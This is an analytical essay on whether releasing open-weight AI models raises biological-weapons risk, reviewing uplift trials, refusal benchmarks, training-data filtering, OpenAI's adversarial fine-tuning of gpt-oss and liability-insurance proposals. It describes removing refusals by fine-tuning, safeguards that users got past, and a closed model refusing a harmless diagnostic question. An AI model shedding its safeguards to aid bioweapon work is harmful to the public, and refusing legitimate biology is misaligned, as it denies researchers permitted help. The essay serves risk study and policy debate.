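### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who find the laboratory results reassuring often point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and find hard to pass on in writing. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the best-known case for its importance in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She studied past weapons programmes and found that money, materials and trained scientists were often not enough. Experienced teams held much of the necessary know-how, which was easily lost when people moved or worked together poorly. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, even a chatbot that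 explains everything perfectly removes only a small part of the difficulty.

In October 2026, seven SecureBio scientists, including Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together very different skills. These range from routine handwork, which a person can learn in days with supervision or weeks without it, to diagnosing failures that nobody has documented, which takes years to learn. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. To show that novices can learn these, they cite the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering biology each year, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. However, most of those students presumably have teachers and a working laboratory, and a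 would-be attacker may have neither.

Both sides can cite the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard, because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet arm managed it on their own, which supports Jia and colleagues. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, so video can evidently convey some of what people call tacit knowledge. However, only about one person in seventeen completed all three core tasks. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps into one continuous project, none of which the trial required.

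Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further than the SecureBio group. They argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security, and that models available in 2024 could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon. They questioned three models, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged the guidance on producing a live virus to be accurate. Like Gopal and colleagues' own sessions with Spicy, this is evidence of what the models provide to knowledgeable users. Brent and McKelvey do not report a control group or any attempt by a novice to follow the advice.

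They also cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to make a large bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes acquire practical skills that experts would have thought beyond him. But he did it in 2011, so it equally shows that someone can succeed without a language model. He also made explosives rather than viruses, which limits the comparison.

The size of the risk depends heavily on how many informed novices could do the practical work. The invented figures used to test 1a3orn's argument assumed that one in a thousand could, so a model added only 4 successes for every 10,000 people who tried. If one in ten could, it would add 400. Brent and McKelvey in effect argue for a figure closer to one in ten, while Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests one closer to one in a thousand. The computer-based studies don't show which is right, because they measure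 only the information stage. Active Site's results also cover the practical stage, but only for three separate tasks in a laboratory that somebody else had prepared.

### Which models the trials used

OpenAI tested GPT-4, Anthropic tested its own closed models, and Active Site blocked all models except those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main models that Zhang and colleagues name are also closed. RAND did not identify the two models it used. These trials compare language models with internet search. None of them compares access to an open-weight model with access to a closed one, which is the comparison needed to judge what publishing the weights adds.

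Active Site's model arm comes closest to an open release, because its models ran without the usual classifiers, as a downloaded model could. Its results suggest that an open model as good as the best of mid-2025 would probably have given novices a modest advantage on each task over internet search alone. Measuring what such a model would add to closed ones would have required a third arm using the same closed models with their ordinary safeguards.

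The Scale AI study gives some indication of how that third arm might have done. The models it tested had safeguards, but Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of the participants given models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. Some may not have had to get past anything, because many questions about laboratory work sound harmless, as 1a3orn had pointed out in 2023, and the models may have just answered. Either way, the safeguards of mid-2025 seem to have hindered these novices little, so an open model of equal ability might not have helped them much more. Developers have tightened their filters since. Anthropic now puts extra biology safeguards on the version of its model that anyone can use and reserves the less restricted version for vetted customers. If those filters work, the difference between an open and a closed model of equal ability is larger now than when these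 novices were tested.

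## Whether future open models add risk, and who should be liable

The best open models are still less capable than the best closed ones, and the size of the gap matters for the forecast Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues made in 2023. They thought Llama 2 was arguably safe enough to release but that its successors would not be.

*Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), found that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help towards weapons of mass destruction than the internet did. NTIA added that later models might, especially if they became much better at multi-step reasoning. A few months earlier, in its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had called current capabilities "a poor proxy" for those of the near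 future. It noted that experts with GPT-4 had scored higher for accuracy on all five measures in OpenAI's trial, though the differences were not statistically significant, and it wanted the government to plan for better models before they arrived. The Center's warning is compatible with NTIA's finding, which covered only the models available in 2024.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each major open model's lag at release, counting from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which was 93 days behind. Most leading open models since 2024 have been two to six months behind at release, with no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1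 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

Government testers have found longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own benchmark results had implied about two. Some of CAISI's tests are not public, so developers cannot prepare for them. Lags calculated from public tests may therefore be too short. In cybersecurity, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for recent open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. All these comparisons are with publicly available closed models, and developers may have had better ones in private.

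The gap seems to be smaller in science than in programming. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on a test of expert-level physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5 and 72 for Claude Opus 4.6. On a private software test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

There is little evidence on biology alone. In *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step data analysis, the strongest open models often produced a workable analysis, but they failed to deliver the final result more often than closed models did. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models one difficult but harmless laboratory question. Quick, who wrote the question and graded the answers, gave Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 85 per cent at their highest effort setting and Claude Opus 5 75 per cent. At the effort setting used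 for Claude, Kimi K3 scored 75 per cent and DeepSeek 60 per cent. One question isn't enough to rank the models, but the results suggest that open models can now give an expert a good answer.

Closed models now score far above experts on written tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest model a score of about 61 per cent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. An open model several months behind would probably still beat the experts comfortably. So the part of the 2023 forecast about models' knowledge has largely come true. It is much less certain that a novice can turn such answers into laboratory results, because the models of mid-2025 helped little in the Active Site trial.

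### Which safeguards survive a download

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its biology classifiers, the filters that stay on the developer's servers when someone downloads a model. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests for help evading DNA order screening. With all safeguards on, every request failed. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

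Published weights also come without account bans or the identity checks that control access to a less restricted version. If OpenAI had published the weights of that early version, the model would have refused almost none of these requests, even unaltered. With the updated version, a user would first have had to fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

Many open models refuse little to begin with. *BioTIER*, a SecureBio study by Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), put 542 expert-written questions to 52 models. A well-behaved public model should refuse the 398 questions that concern dangerous or sensitive biology and answer the other 144. The table gives the share of the 398 that some of the models refused, using the July 2026 rerun for the four models that the team tested twice.

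| Model | Weights | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% |

Every open model refused fewer than half of the questions, but so did some closed models. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused only about one in ten. The scoring counts any substantive answer, correct or not, as a failure to refuse, so these figures measure willingness to answer, not uplift. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious model on the dangerous questions, answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless ones.

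Closed models' scores also changed within weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's fell by 15, with no new model in either case. A company can tighten or loosen the safeguards on a closed model at any time, but a developer cannot do this to copies that people have already downloaded.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts open models around four months behind closed ones and concludes that the best closed safeguards give "little practical security" while capable, permissive open models are freely available. If so, a closed developer's safeguards mostly delay misuse. Governments and laboratories could use those few months to prepare, but the safeguards would achieve much more if no open model followed.

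### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering the training data is the main answer to Gopal and colleagues' view that no safeguard would hold once the weights were public. In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When they tried to restore the missing knowledge, the filtered models resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

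This is good evidence against the claim that no safeguard can survive release, but the protection has limits. A filtered model could still use the missing information when the researchers gave it that information, and it could do the same with information from a search tool. It would then be able to help an attacker understand any paper the attacker could find. The models were also tiny by the standards of 2026, and someone with more money and data could train them for longer.

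OpenAI had less success with a milder form of filtering. For its open model gpt-oss, it removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut, and found no clear difference in biology performance. Perhaps halving the data is too little, because a model can still learn a fact from half as many copies.

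Filtering may be even harder for models that work directly with DNA and protein sequences. The developers of one such model, Evo, left viruses that infect organisms such as plants and animals out of its training data. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, less than a month after Evo's release somebody had trained it on shell proteins from a class of viruses that infect humans. Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to test such filters, but thought it unclear how well the filters work against people determined to get around them.

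### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. To simulate this attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biology problems and on using a web browser. This test was much more demanding than the hackathon's, which used only light fine-tuning.

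The altered model scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and led by one point on the other. In tests run with SecureBio, the two were about level. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of its "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help towards known biological threats. On most tests, an existing open model also came close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both findings in its account of the risks of release.

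Unlike the 2023 study, the test had a real baseline, but it measured models' scores rather than what people could do with them. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated what gpt-oss added beyond those models. They also compared it with a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent the most that an attacker could get out of a closed model by trickery. Real users of o3 might get less, in which case the comparison understates what publishing the weights added.

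### How small increases add up

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 in every 10,000 people who try to make a biological weapon succeed with internet search alone, and that each new open model raises the success rate by a tenth. The first model raises the figure from 5 to 5.5, which its developer could fairly call a minimal increase. After sixteen such releases the figure is about 23, more than four times where it started, even though no developer did anything that looks reckless compared with the previous release.

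Real progress may not compound like this. Better advice may stop helping once the remaining obstacles are materials and practical skill, and some releases may add nothing. But the example shows why OpenAI's finding can be correct without settling whether open release is safe. What a model adds to those already available is a reasonable test for a developer deciding whether to publish it, but a government deciding whether to permit open release in general has to consider how much risk all the releases add together.

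For the same reason, there is a limit to how much any one developer can reduce risk by withholding its weights. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, about three months behind the leading Chinese one. If Amazon had kept Ergo closed, the best model available to an attacker would still have been the Chinese one.

### Greenblatt's estimate and the case for openness

In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Soon afterwards, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that releasing the weights of models with that ability would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping them closed with good safeguards.

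Nearly all of these deaths come from a small chance of a very large pandemic. Greenblatt assumed that Covid-19 killed about 30 million people and thought that open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either an increase of about 0.33 points or including the chance of worse pandemics. Greenblatt called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many minimally competent people want to attempt such an attack. Open models have since passed Opus 4 in general ability, so the releases that worried Greenblatt have probably happened.

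Even so, Greenblatt advised people who worry most about losing control of AI not to campaign against such releases. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and thought that open models reduce it, because researchers outside the companies can study and retrain them and because they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt concluded that this later benefit probably outweighs the deaths, but would not campaign for release either, because the deaths are a grave harm and the benefit is uncertain. Greenblatt also expected release to become harmful on balance once models could greatly speed up AI research or the development of new weapons, and said that open release at this level is much harder to defend for someone who puts the risk of takeover much lower or thinks companies could give outside researchers enough access to closed models.

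Most advocates of openness point to its practical benefits. NTIA noted that, besides helping research and privacy, open weights let independent auditors check a developer's safety claims. Clinics that must keep patient data in-house could use gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single high-end graphics processor and nearly matched o3 on OpenAI's test of health conversations. Biologists have another reason to favor open models, which may answer legitimate questions that closed models refuse. Claude Opus 5.5 cited biosecurity in refusing Constantinides and Quick's question about a method for diagnosing infections, but every open model they tried answered it.

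### Liability and compulsory insurance

Gopal and colleagues proposed making the original developer liable for a pandemic caused with an altered version of its model, but they did not ask for a ban on open weights. They worried that the law the European Union was then drafting would instead hold liable whoever had tuned the model and posted the altered version. That person might be anonymous and certainly could not pay for the damage.

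Lawmakers would first define a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the economic damage, perhaps as a fraction of the toll of Covid-19. Liability would change only for events above that threshold. A developer who had released a model's weights would then be liable for the damage the model contributed to, directly or indirectly, no matter who had used it, provided there was evidence that the risk was known. The same would apply if thieves or an employee had taken the weights. Every developer who released weights would have to insure against this liability or face severe criminal penalties.

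The insurer would base the premium on evaluations of what the model can do. If there were no feasible path from the model to a catastrophe, the insurance would be free. If the evaluations were poor, the insurer would be less certain of the risk and would charge more. Developers would therefore have a reason to hire good evaluators, without a regulator having to specify the tests.

The precedent is nuclear power, where the owner of a plant is liable for the damage it causes regardless of fault. The comparison is imperfect because a failed reactor is easy to identify, while an attacker may have used several models or left no record of which one helped. The Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear liability law, also caps what the industry must pay. Gopal and colleagues allowed for a cap on liability for AI models too, but if it were set far below the cost of a pandemic, the public would pay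 most of that cost and insurance premiums would be too low for the risk.

1a3orn thought the scheme amounted to a ban, though it sounded less like one, and argued that if the government had required catastrophe insurance for open-source software in 1995, developers would have released almost none of it. a_g, who co-wrote the study, considered the scheme modest, and more so than identity checks and safeguards on closed services. The software analogy seems unfair to the scheme as written, because a word processor offers no path to mass death and its insurance would be free. But someone would still have to pay for the evaluation to prove that it was harmless in this sense, which could deter a student or a small laboratory.

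Whether insurance amounts to a ban on openly releasing capable models depends on the size of the risk. Greenblatt valued the expected yearly damage from open models at $100 billion to $1 trillion. If insurers agreed, premiums would end open release at that level of capability. If the true figure is a thousand times smaller, developers would together have to pay $100 million to $1 billion a year, which Amazon or Meta could afford but a university could not. The trials so far don't give insurers a basis for choosing between these figures.

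The proposal also covers only released or stolen weights. If an attacker used a closed model as a tutor, which 1a3orn thought possible, its developer would owe nothing. One advantage of premiums tied to capability over OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss is that a developer could not avoid them by pointing to an equally capable model that was already available. But a national law would be hard to enforce against foreign developers, and the leading open models are Chinese.

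Other proposals would restrict access directly. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggested that the government consider narrow export controls on models with worrying biological capabilities. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, suggests reserving some of the most sensitive abilities for researchers who have proved their identity and credentials.

No government seems to have enacted the 2023 scheme. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models, which came into force in August 2025, press developers to analyze risk more formally, as Marshall and colleagues note, but do not require catastrophe insurance. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability the same year. Two American state laws of 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents,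 but neither requires them to insure against harm that others cause with their released weights.
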